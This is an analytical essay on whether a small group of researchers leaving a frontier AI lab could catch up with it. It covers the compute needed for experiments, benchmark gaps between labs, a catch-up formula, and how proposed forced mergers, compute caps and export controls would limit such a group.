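Someone could repeat every training run in the transformer paper on one rented H100 for about $100. Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s, which together cost $105,000 to $210,000 a year to rent, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. A limit on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half.

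The experiments are getting larger, however. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, total operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money on their experiments.

Barnett calculates that if these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 operations and hardware as fast as 1,000 H100s. A well-funded group could still afford that. On H100s, 10^24 operations would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million. If the fifty researchers kept $900 million of their first $1 billion for experiments, they could pay for 320 to 640 sets of experiments of that size.

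### What the count leaves out

The money would buy them far fewer working methods than that. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in papers about successful methods. Failed ideas and early trials also took compute, and nobody outside the labs knows how much. If the true totals were ten times higher, the difference would equal about two and a half years of growth on his trend.

Barnett's totals usually leave out the compute used to test a method after it is published. A paper may introduce a method with small models, and other teams may then use much more compute to check that it works in large ones. The totals also leave out methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have never published. A departing group would know these methods best, and the labs may have needed much larger experiments to find them.

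Barnett also excluded post-training, which he thought might need less compute for experiments than pretraining does. That was reasonable at the time, but labs have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, especially on long coding tasks.

Barnett's estimate also leaves out how researchers would adapt to a strict compute limit. They mostly had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under his caps, they could have used smaller models and stopped unpromising runs sooner, so more than half of the innovations might have survived. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow this kind of progress dramatically. If he is right, a merged lab couldn't stop former staff from inventing new methods just by keeping its chips.

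But half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a small improvement in training stability. He suggests that later work measure the value of each method.

### Methods that pay off at large scale

Some methods save a larger share of compute as the training run gets bigger, so they may look useless in a small lab's experiments.

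Suppose that a model's error falls steadily as training compute rises, and that it falls faster with a new design than with an old one. Call the two rates a and b, so that the error is proportional to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is the compute. If the designs are equally good at some small amount of compute C₀, the saving from the new design in a larger run is:

saving = (C ÷ C₀)^(b/a − 1)

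Suppose the new design's rate is 20 percent higher and the two designs perform equally at 10^21 FLOP. A run of that size costs at most $2,800 on H100s and would show no benefit. At 10^22 FLOP, the old design would need 1.6 times as much compute to match the new one. It would need about 7 times as much to match a run about the size of Mistral's Large 4, and about 14 times as much to match one the size of Grok 4's.

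In this example, a small lab that invented the new design would help its larger rivals more than itself. A rival with ten times as much compute would get 1.6 times as much benefit from it, so the gap in effective compute would grow from tenfold to sixteenfold.

The transformer seems to be a method of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to large models, they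 could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

Together with Barnett's figures, this means the transformer was one of the innovations that took the least compute to discover, and probably the most valuable. Sutskever is right that inventing it took very few chips. But most of its value went to labs that could use it to train much larger models, which fits Epoch AI's more general argument about methods whose benefits grow with scale.

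Small labs can compare designs without a frontier-sized run by training each one at several sizes and measuring how quickly it improves. If the measurements are good, a 20 percent difference in those rates should be visible over a hundredfold range of compute. But forecasts from these runs become less reliable the further they extend beyond the sizes tested, and the distance to the frontier is growing. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the compute used for the experiments in Barnett's study.

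Small labs may also be more willing to try unusual ideas. Epoch AI points out that a failed experiment costs a frontier lab far more in a huge training run, so the largest labs may prefer methods they trust. Even so, Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Compute may be only part of the reason, since almost anyone could have afforded the transformer experiments, and Google also employed the people who thought of the transformer.

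A departing group could match the frontier through better methods alone only if it found a very large improvement that its rivals missed. Barnett uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If the fifty researchers spent their whole $1 billion on one run and the largest runs are ten times the size of Grok 4's, they would need a tenfold reduction in compute, or about two years of normal progress. If they spent a tenth of the money on the final run, they would need a 70-fold to 140-fold reduction, or about four years of progress.

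Secrecy could protect a new method for a while. Sutskever told Patel that when one company releases something clearly better, the others won't know how it works but will know that something different is possible and start looking for it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. A lab with a new method might have only months to profit from it, and would need a large cluster ready from the start. SSI has arranged access to one before publishing anything about its method.

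### AI agents as researchers

Being able to discover new methods with little compute matters more if AI agents can do much of the research. Agents can write code, run experiments and watch for problems during training, which would help a group of fifty that has to do the work of several hundred people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. By OpenAI's estimate, agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

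A departing group with $1 billion could afford $2,400 of AI a day for each researcher. For fifty researchers, that would come to $120,000 a day, or $30 million over 250 working days, which is 3 percent of the group's money. The agents' high success rate in monitoring is especially useful to such a group, because someone has to watch a large training run day and night. Agents would help less with building the serving software, and the group would still need experienced engineers for that.

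Agents are also getting better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them. The comparison was the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. The best models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

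Anyone can buy access to Opus 5.5. If the result carried over to a whole research program, the fifty could learn as much from $900 million of experiments as those experts would from about $2.1 billion. It probably won't carry over fully, because eight self-contained problems are much easier to score than years of work on a new kind of model, and people who had run a frontier lab's experiments might do better than the recruited experts.

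The result could also reduce the advantage that leavers have. One of the main things they take with them is good judgment about which experiments to run, and this would set them apart less if every lab could buy something similar. They would still know which unpublished methods had failed at their old lab, and a public model is unlikely to contain that information.

Large labs can use the same agents, often with better models and nearly always in larger numbers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, launched in 2026, scored 16.2 points higher than the previous version on OpenAI's own index of how well models help to build their successors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI's staff can use such models before customers can. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the effect on research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. The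 capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

A lab may gain only so much from running many agents. When Patel asked about a million copies of Sutskever working in a data center, Sutskever said he expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently. He also said that pretrained models resemble each other because companies train them on much the same data. If he is right, a lab with a million agents will have far fewer than a million independent ideas, and a small group with an unusual approach could still find something the lab has missed.

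The agents' ideas also have to be tested, so if agents make code and proposals very easy to produce, research will depend even more on how many experiments a lab can run. Agents probably help a departing group most in its first year, when it has too few engineers and must rebuild software that its old lab already has. After that, the lab with more chips gains more from them.

This assumes that the fifty can buy good agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and it's unclear how much ordinary coding help that rules out for a rival lab. The group could run an open-weight model instead, but it would be worse at research, and running it would take chips away from experiments.

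## How far behind these groups are, and how much skill can make up

As Mistral's chart of coding scores showed, labs' own figures are a poor guide to who is ahead. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every lab's models and averages the results into its Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index, launched on October 27, 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted areas: office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

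Amazon (2026) offers a second comparison. When it released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it also tested rival models on private tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. The table shows both sets of scores.

| Lab | Origin | Model | Estimated training FLOP | Index, version 5 | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | left OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 65 | – |
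| Anthropic | left OpenAI | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58 | 85% |
| OpenAI | established lab | GPT-6 Astra | – | 57 | 81% |
| Google DeepMind | established lab | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 50 | – |
| Moonshot | Chinese startup | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 | 46 | 59% |
| DeepSeek | Chinese hedge fund | V4.1 Flash | 3 × 10^24 for V3 | 32 | – |
| Z.ai | Chinese startup | GLM-5.3 | – | 32 | 44% |
| Thinking Machines | left OpenAI | Inkling 2 Small | 5 × 10^24 | 31 | 51% |
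| Mistral | left DeepMind and Meta | Large 4 | 1–2 × 10^25 | 26 | 39% |
| Reflection AI | left DeepMind | Beam | 6 × 10^24 | – | 26% |
| xAI | left several labs | Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | – | – |

Fable 5.2 came out in November and took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* confirms Large 4's score of 26. On November 20, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Thinking Machines' laptop-sized Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20.

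The compute figures are rough. Those for Inkling 2 Small and Beam assume that each model was trained on 45 trillion tokens, like the first Inkling. Beam has 23 billion active parameters, according to a Reflection statement quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro probably took much more compute than K2. It has 3 trillion parameters, three times as many as K2, and Moonshot made it by giving K3 more post-training, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). The leading American labs disclose too little for an estimate.

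Among the smaller labs, more compute didn't reliably mean a higher score. Inkling 2 Small scored five points more than Large 4 with perhaps a quarter to a half of the training compute, although it writes very long answers to reach that score.

The index also shows how narrow some gains are. Mistral reports that three extra weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 13 points, but its score on the index rose by only one point. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the index, so the gain there could account for that whole point. Large 4 is weakest in science, where Raschka calculates a score of 13, compared with about 41 for office work.

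The spinouts' models do especially badly on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks that a model carries out on a computer. In Amazon's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 68 percent, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 36 percent, and Large 4, Inkling 2 Small and Beam each scored about 3 percent or less.

### Why the gap grew from 3 points to 12

On October 23, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the previous version of the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that this was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Kimi scored 46 on version 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Neither model had changed, so the gap grew from three points to 12 entirely because the tests changed.

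One reason is that more of the tests were private. Anyone can download a public test, and its questions often end up on web pages that labs use as training data. A lab can also write practice tasks that closely resemble a public test without copying any of its questions. Training on the questions or on close imitations is much harder if the lab has never seen the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given private tests more weight in September and dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy for the best models. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index.

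But private tests explain only part of the change. The index is a weighted average, so a test's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the two models' scores. The table shows the four tests that contributed most among those with published scores.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
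| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

Together these tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The differences on the other five tests nearly cancel out, partly because Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

FrontierCode and CritPt are private, but Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which contributed almost 7 of the 12 points, don't seem to be. The four tests that Artificial Analysis describes as private make up 55 percent of the index, and adding either of those two would take the total past 60 percent.

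All four tests in the table were new or revised in version 5, so labs had had little time to prepare for them. The tests were also hard enough for the strongest models to pull ahead. The older index had probably made Kimi look closer to the frontier than it was, because labs had trained for its tests and those tests no longer separated the best models well.

Amazon's results support the same conclusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78 percent on DeepSWE, a public test, and Opus 5.5 scored 71 percent, but Kimi was 27 points behind on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon isn't neutral, since it sells Ergo and has invested heavily in Anthropic, and its tasks may differ from DeepSWE in ways besides being private. But it had little reason to make Kimi look worse than the open models other than Ergo, and Kimi scored highest among those.

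The gap was even larger for models that people could download. Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when version 5 came out, so the best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

This 26-point gap lasted only eight days, until Moonshot published the weights on November 4, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day. The 12-point figure is a better measure of what a lab with limited compute can build, while the 26-point figure matters more to a departing group that wanted to start from someone else's weights during those eight days. Both figures were soon out of date, because Fable 5.2 scored 65, which put Kimi 19 points behind.

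The gap also depends on how much a user spends. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 and costs $1.18, according to Artificial Analysis. The two are four points apart at a similar price, but Opus 5.5 gains another 23 points when the user pays about ten times as much.

### Days behind and points behind

Open models look better when the gap is measured in time. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

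Raschka used the Progress Index for this because the Intelligence Index's tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis designed the Progress Index to compare models released years apart. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. This allows two models to be compared through their results on overlapping tests, even if they weren't run on exactly the same ones.

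| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 days |

On December 3, Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier.

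A given gap in points is a shorter lag in time when the frontier is moving quickly, so a lab can be far behind in points but only a few months behind in time. Between early June and the start of September, the best score by a closed model rose by about 14 points, or one point every six days. Over the next three months it rose by about 31, or one point every three days. If the frontier had kept to its summer pace, Kimi's 31-point gap would have amounted to about 186 days, twice the lag that Raschka found.

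The two measures also change at different times. Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release only because time passed. The gap in points changes only when someone releases a better model or the tests change.

A point has no fixed size either. Epoch AI says the scale of its own Capabilities Index is arbitrary, since it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that points don't rise in proportion to test accuracy. So Kimi's 31-point gap on the Progress Index can't be compared directly with its 19-point gap on the Intelligence Index.

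Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer. Labs probably did, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents). They find that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. Raschka's lags show no such steady fall, but they are measured against the best current model, which keeps improving, while the first model of an era is a fixed target. Cloutier and colleagues also chose their tests for each era partly by personal taste, so the exact halving seems less reliable.

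### How much of a model's score comes from compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tries to separate the effects of compute and skill. It records the training compute and MMLU-Pro score of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the academic knowledge test MMLU.

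They then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Theirs predicted a model's score from its training compute, its release period and the company that developed it. They attributed any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the individual model.

Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50 percent after adjusting for guessing would rise to about 69 percent. The effect of release period reflects methods that the whole industry learned. Between the start and end of the data, these methods improved results as much as 7.5 times as much compute would have. The "secret sauce" in the paper's title is the company's effect, which includes private methods, better data and the use of stronger models as teachers.

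At the frontier, compute mattered far more than anything else. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By their estimates, compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, so even a large gain from better methods was small by comparison.

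Part of that result depends on a doubtful estimate. The study uses a figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. That is eight times as much as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a later model. If the real figure was a tenth of the one used, compute would still account for more than four-fifths of the improvement since Llama 2 by the same calculation. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from this unofficial source, and compute remained the main factor.

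Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in scores. Many of the models were similar in size, so skill, data and purpose could account for more of the differences. A departing group that builds sub-frontier models would be competing with those similarly sized models.

### The 61-fold and 41-fold differences

The largest difference between developers, about 61-fold, was between Microsoft and a group of small developers, not between two leading labs. A difference that large would more than make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Converting the study's other estimates in the same way gives factors, relative to the same small developers, of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 5 for Meta and 2.3 for DeepSeek.

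The well-known labs were therefore within about a factor of five of each other. This estimate is uncertain because the margins of error for OpenAI and Anthropic include the possibility of no advantage at all. DeepSeek's low figure is surprising given how little compute V3 needed. That figure would be misleading if the calculation counted all the parameters of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models instead of only the active ones.

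Models from the same company also differed greatly. After allowing for release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this gap must come from errors in the compute estimates, and some from companies building models for different purposes. But it also suggests that a good team can't count on repeating its best work. A disappointing first model from the fifty researchers would therefore be weak evidence of what their second could do.

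The study found its largest efficiency gains well below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15 percent fell about 50-fold. This somewhat exaggerates what a new lab could save, because Nvidia made the efficient model in that comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training it further. The figure appears to count only the further training, not the compute used to train the larger model.

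The data have other limits. They end in March 2025, before the release of most models that now do long coding tasks. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. The main results come from one test of academic knowledge, although a set of competition mathematics problems gave similar results. Of the 809 models, 770 derive from 211 base models, so the sample contains far fewer independent training runs than models.

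The study is good evidence that scale drove progress at the frontier through early 2025. It can't show how much skill matters in reinforcement learning, where many of the later gains came from.

### How long catching up takes

A simple calculation shows how compute, skill and time trade off. Suppose the old lab's best model took *G* times as much training compute as the departing group can use. The group gets *k* times as much from each operation as the old lab did when it trained that model. Better methods then multiply the group's training efficiency by *a* each year, while its compute stays the same.

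On the day they leave, the group's best possible run is worth k/G of the old lab's. After t years it is worth k × a^t / G. It matches the old lab's model when this reaches 1, which gives:

t = ln(G ÷ k) ÷ ln(a)

Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute as Mistral's Large 4 at the upper end of its estimate, so 25 is a realistic gap for a group with a few thousand chips. Barnett used an improvement of about threefold a year. With G = 25 and a = 3, a group with no advantage in skill (k = 1) needs ln(25) ÷ ln(3), or 2.9 years. A group with k = 5 needs 1.5 years. The table gives the results for other gaps.

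| Compute gap (G) | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 25 | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |

For researchers who have just left the leading lab, k = 1 is the natural starting point, because they know the methods that made its model. Their actual k may be lower until they have rebuilt the lab's data and software. To reach k = 5, they would have to improve on their old lab's methods very quickly or learn a lot from other companies' models. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Although this is Moonshot's claim about its own product, it suggests how much a strong team might gain from a new design.

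The yearly rate of improvement is also uncertain. The 7.5-fold gain in the MIT study took about 20 months, measured between the midpoints of its first and last periods, which is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But in the study's estimates, the whole gain came between the first and second of its three periods. If the group's methods improved only twofold a year, it would need 4.6 years with no skill advantage and 2.3 years with k = 5.

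These times don't include the work of starting a lab. Thinking Machines took seventeen months to release its first model, though a lab could do some of that work while methods improved. The final training run adds a few more months.

### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

The calculation only estimates when the group would match the model it left behind. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If methods there also improve threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as extra chips, grows about fifteenfold a year.

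After 1.5 years, the frontier would have about 53 times the effective compute it had when the group left, and after 2.9 years, about 2,800 times. In December 2026, a lab 2.9 years behind the frontier would have a model equal to GPT-4, and a lab 1.5 years behind would have something like OpenAI's o3. Both would be useful, but few customers would pay for the GPT-4 equivalent when far better models are free to download.

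If the group's compute instead grows as fast as the leaders', its effective compute would also rise fifteenfold a year, and the lag would stay at ln(G ÷ k) ÷ ln(15) years. For a 25-fold gap, that is about fourteen months with k = 1 and seven months with k = 5. So a one-time payment of $1 billion is much less valuable to a departing group than an income that lets it keep buying chips.

The trend may not last, since the world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than fivefold a year. If the leaders slowed down, a group with fixed compute would fall behind more slowly, but it would still take just as long to reach the level the frontier was at when its members left.

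### Epoch AI's verdict on a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concluded that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete with them by being more efficient. It examined three ways to try: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put a smaller lab ahead, as copying methods and training on outputs mainly help it follow.

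An improvement that both sides can use, such as DeepSeek's published methods, leaves a tenfold gap in place. Large labs also learn from smaller rivals by reading published papers and hiring their researchers. Distillation is the clearest exception, because the leaders have no stronger public model to learn from, but its several-fold saving is too small to close a tenfold gap.

This fits the lags that Raschka measured, which ranged from two to six months. Suppose copying and distillation together are worth a factor of three to five, and a lab's compute grows as fast as the leaders'. A tenfold gap in compute would then act like a gap of between two- and a little over threefold, which by the formula above means a lag of about three to five months. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows Moonshot's or Amazon's real compute gap, but the calculation shows how a lab with far fewer chips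 can be only a few months behind.

Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a surprise, especially if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It expects the gap between American and Chinese labs to stay the same or grow over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the American data center boom. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening.

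Epoch AI's verdict is a little less discouraging for a departing group, because it was writing about rivals who lacked inside knowledge of the leaders' methods. But that knowledge would help the fifty only once, while the leaders would benefit from their advantage in chips every year.

### Meta in 2025: plenty of compute but weaker models

A lab can also have ample compute and still fall behind, as Meta did. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Yet when Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, it claimed only that the better one, Maverick, was roughly level with V3 in reasoning and coding. Meta also offered no reasoning model, three months after DeepSeek published a method for making one.

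Maverick's training run was fairly small. The model has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3. The bigger disappointment was Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that Meta announced at the same time. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some sixteen times as much as V3. Meta never released it, and Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it for a closed model.

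Outsiders can't say exactly what went wrong. Meta had lost some good people, including the two Llama researchers who co-founded Mistral, but it still employed many others. Its response suggests it thought it was short of talent. In the summer of 2025 it began offering enormous pay packages to researchers at other labs, including Andrew Tulloch.

The hiring seems to have helped, but slowly. By October 2026 Meta had a competitive closed model, Muse Wonder. A version of it came first on one of the nine tests in version 5 of the index, but no Meta model was among the top six overall. Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Muse Wonder on the previous version. According to Marshall, Meta's largest open model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, trailed the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 28 percent on Amazon's private tasks, compared with 51 percent for Inkling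 2 Small, from a far smaller company.

Under the formula, a lab that has as many chips as the leaders but gets a fifth as much from them is as far behind as a lab that matches the leaders' skill but has a fifth of their chips. Meta could try to fix its problem by hiring, and people can change jobs in weeks. Excellent researchers without chips have to wait for someone to build and sell them a cluster. The fifty might therefore close more of the gap by joining a company in Meta's position than by starting their own lab, if the merger left such a company out.

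## What a forced merger of the labs would take away

The spinouts described so far could all find someone outside their old lab to sell them chips, invest in them or publish models they could build on. A forced merger could remove some of that support. How much would depend on the merger's terms, which differ widely among the published proposals.

### What the proposals would merge

In a 2024 essay, Forethought considers merging all Western AGI development into a single project. Pooling the labs' compute would speed the project up, and a longer lead over China could let it slow down later, when the systems become dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own labs. Security could improve or worsen, because one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but spies would try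 harder to get in.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Without Western competitors, a merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, and few people outside it would have the skills to notice if someone inside misused them. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good. It also doubts that one is inevitable. For example, if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

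A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more specific about who would hold the chips. It is based on Intelsat, through which many governments jointly owned communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build its models. Half of its data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches.

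Member countries would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, twice the total used to train Grok 4. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, a run at that limit would cost $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion. The fifty researchers couldn't afford one with their first $1 billion, so the rules on chip sales would matter more to them. Under those rules, only members could buy chips at least as good as the H100.

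*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes far lower limits. It calls for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, not a joint project. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At 30 percent of full speed, 16 H100s take 24 days to perform 10^22 operations. Even Olmo 3, trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, would have slightly exceeded the 10^24 limit.

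The US government might not need to formally ban rival projects. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defense contracts. A government project could use it to claim so much compute that nobody else could do a frontier run. She notes that lawyers might contest this, especially if Congress or the courts hadn't approved it. Others favor a takeover for financial reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for one if investors lose faith. Anthropic's record share sale in November makes that less likely for now.

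### What earlier leavers relied on

Anthropic got its chips partly because Amazon and Google both wanted a strong competitor to OpenAI as a customer. After a merger, one body would buy far more compute than anyone else. Cloud companies might welcome the fifty as a way to depend less on that customer, but they would also have more to lose by annoying it, particularly if it could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

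Investors would probably still fund a departing group, but with less money. They funded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence because either company might grow into one of the most valuable in the world. A legal limit on training runs would rule that out. A business like Mistral's would still make sense, so the fifty could hope for funding closer to Mistral's $3.9 billion than to Anthropic's $141 billion.

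Access to the best models' outputs would depend on the merged lab. Forethought suggests one version in which the lab would share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which could fine-tune them and sell access. The fifty could become such a company if the terms allowed it.

The government can also cut off access quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12, 2026, the government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that before lifting the order, the government worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American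 interests.

Published weights would be the hardest of these to take away, because the labs that release the strongest ones would be outside a merger of the American labs. But Forethought's international project would encourage China to join, and if it did, Chinese labs would need permission for their largest training runs.

The fifty would also want to use what they know, but a merged lab could sue them over trade secrets, as Microsoft feared Inflection might. Government rules could restrict them more. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter ending the June controls mentions "deemed exports", which occur when a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. If the government applied the same rule to unpublished training methods, an American in the group might need a license to explain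 one to a French colleague.

Some people want even stricter rules. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter on it called for a ban on founding new AI labs and for penalties on researchers who pass on new knowledge, citing the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but that he was open to them given enough political support.

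### Why companies couldn't move abroad but people could

If American rules became too strict, the fifty could try to work in another country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines this option for whole companies.

Chips are the main obstacle. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centers in the United States. Shipping a chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner stays the same, and the president can restrict exports without asking Congress. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would have to move millions. A company that left its chips behind would struggle to replace them, because the US government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from the American equipment and software they need.

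Money would be nearly as hard to move. Under an emergency powers law, the president can freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners in response to an unusual threat from abroad. Nearly all major international banks do business in the United States, so they would have to avoid the company, which might then struggle even to pay salaries. Redwood also expects the government to treat taking model weights abroad as a crime. A very capable model that appeared overseas without a large training run would look suspicious.

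Redwood thinks the government could stop a company from leaving far more easily than it could nationalize one, since seizing private property generally requires Congress to act. The government could therefore impose controls on leaving some time before a merger.

One objection from readers of the post was that the government may be less strict than Redwood expects, since it has let Nvidia sell chips to China and has allowed new data centers in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence but replied that chip sales earn money for American companies, and that the government can stop them later but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. Another reader doubted that export rules currently cover model weights, though that objection looks weaker after the June order, which applied export controls to the use of a model. Someone else argued that within a few years, the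 location of today's chips will matter less than where companies install new ones.

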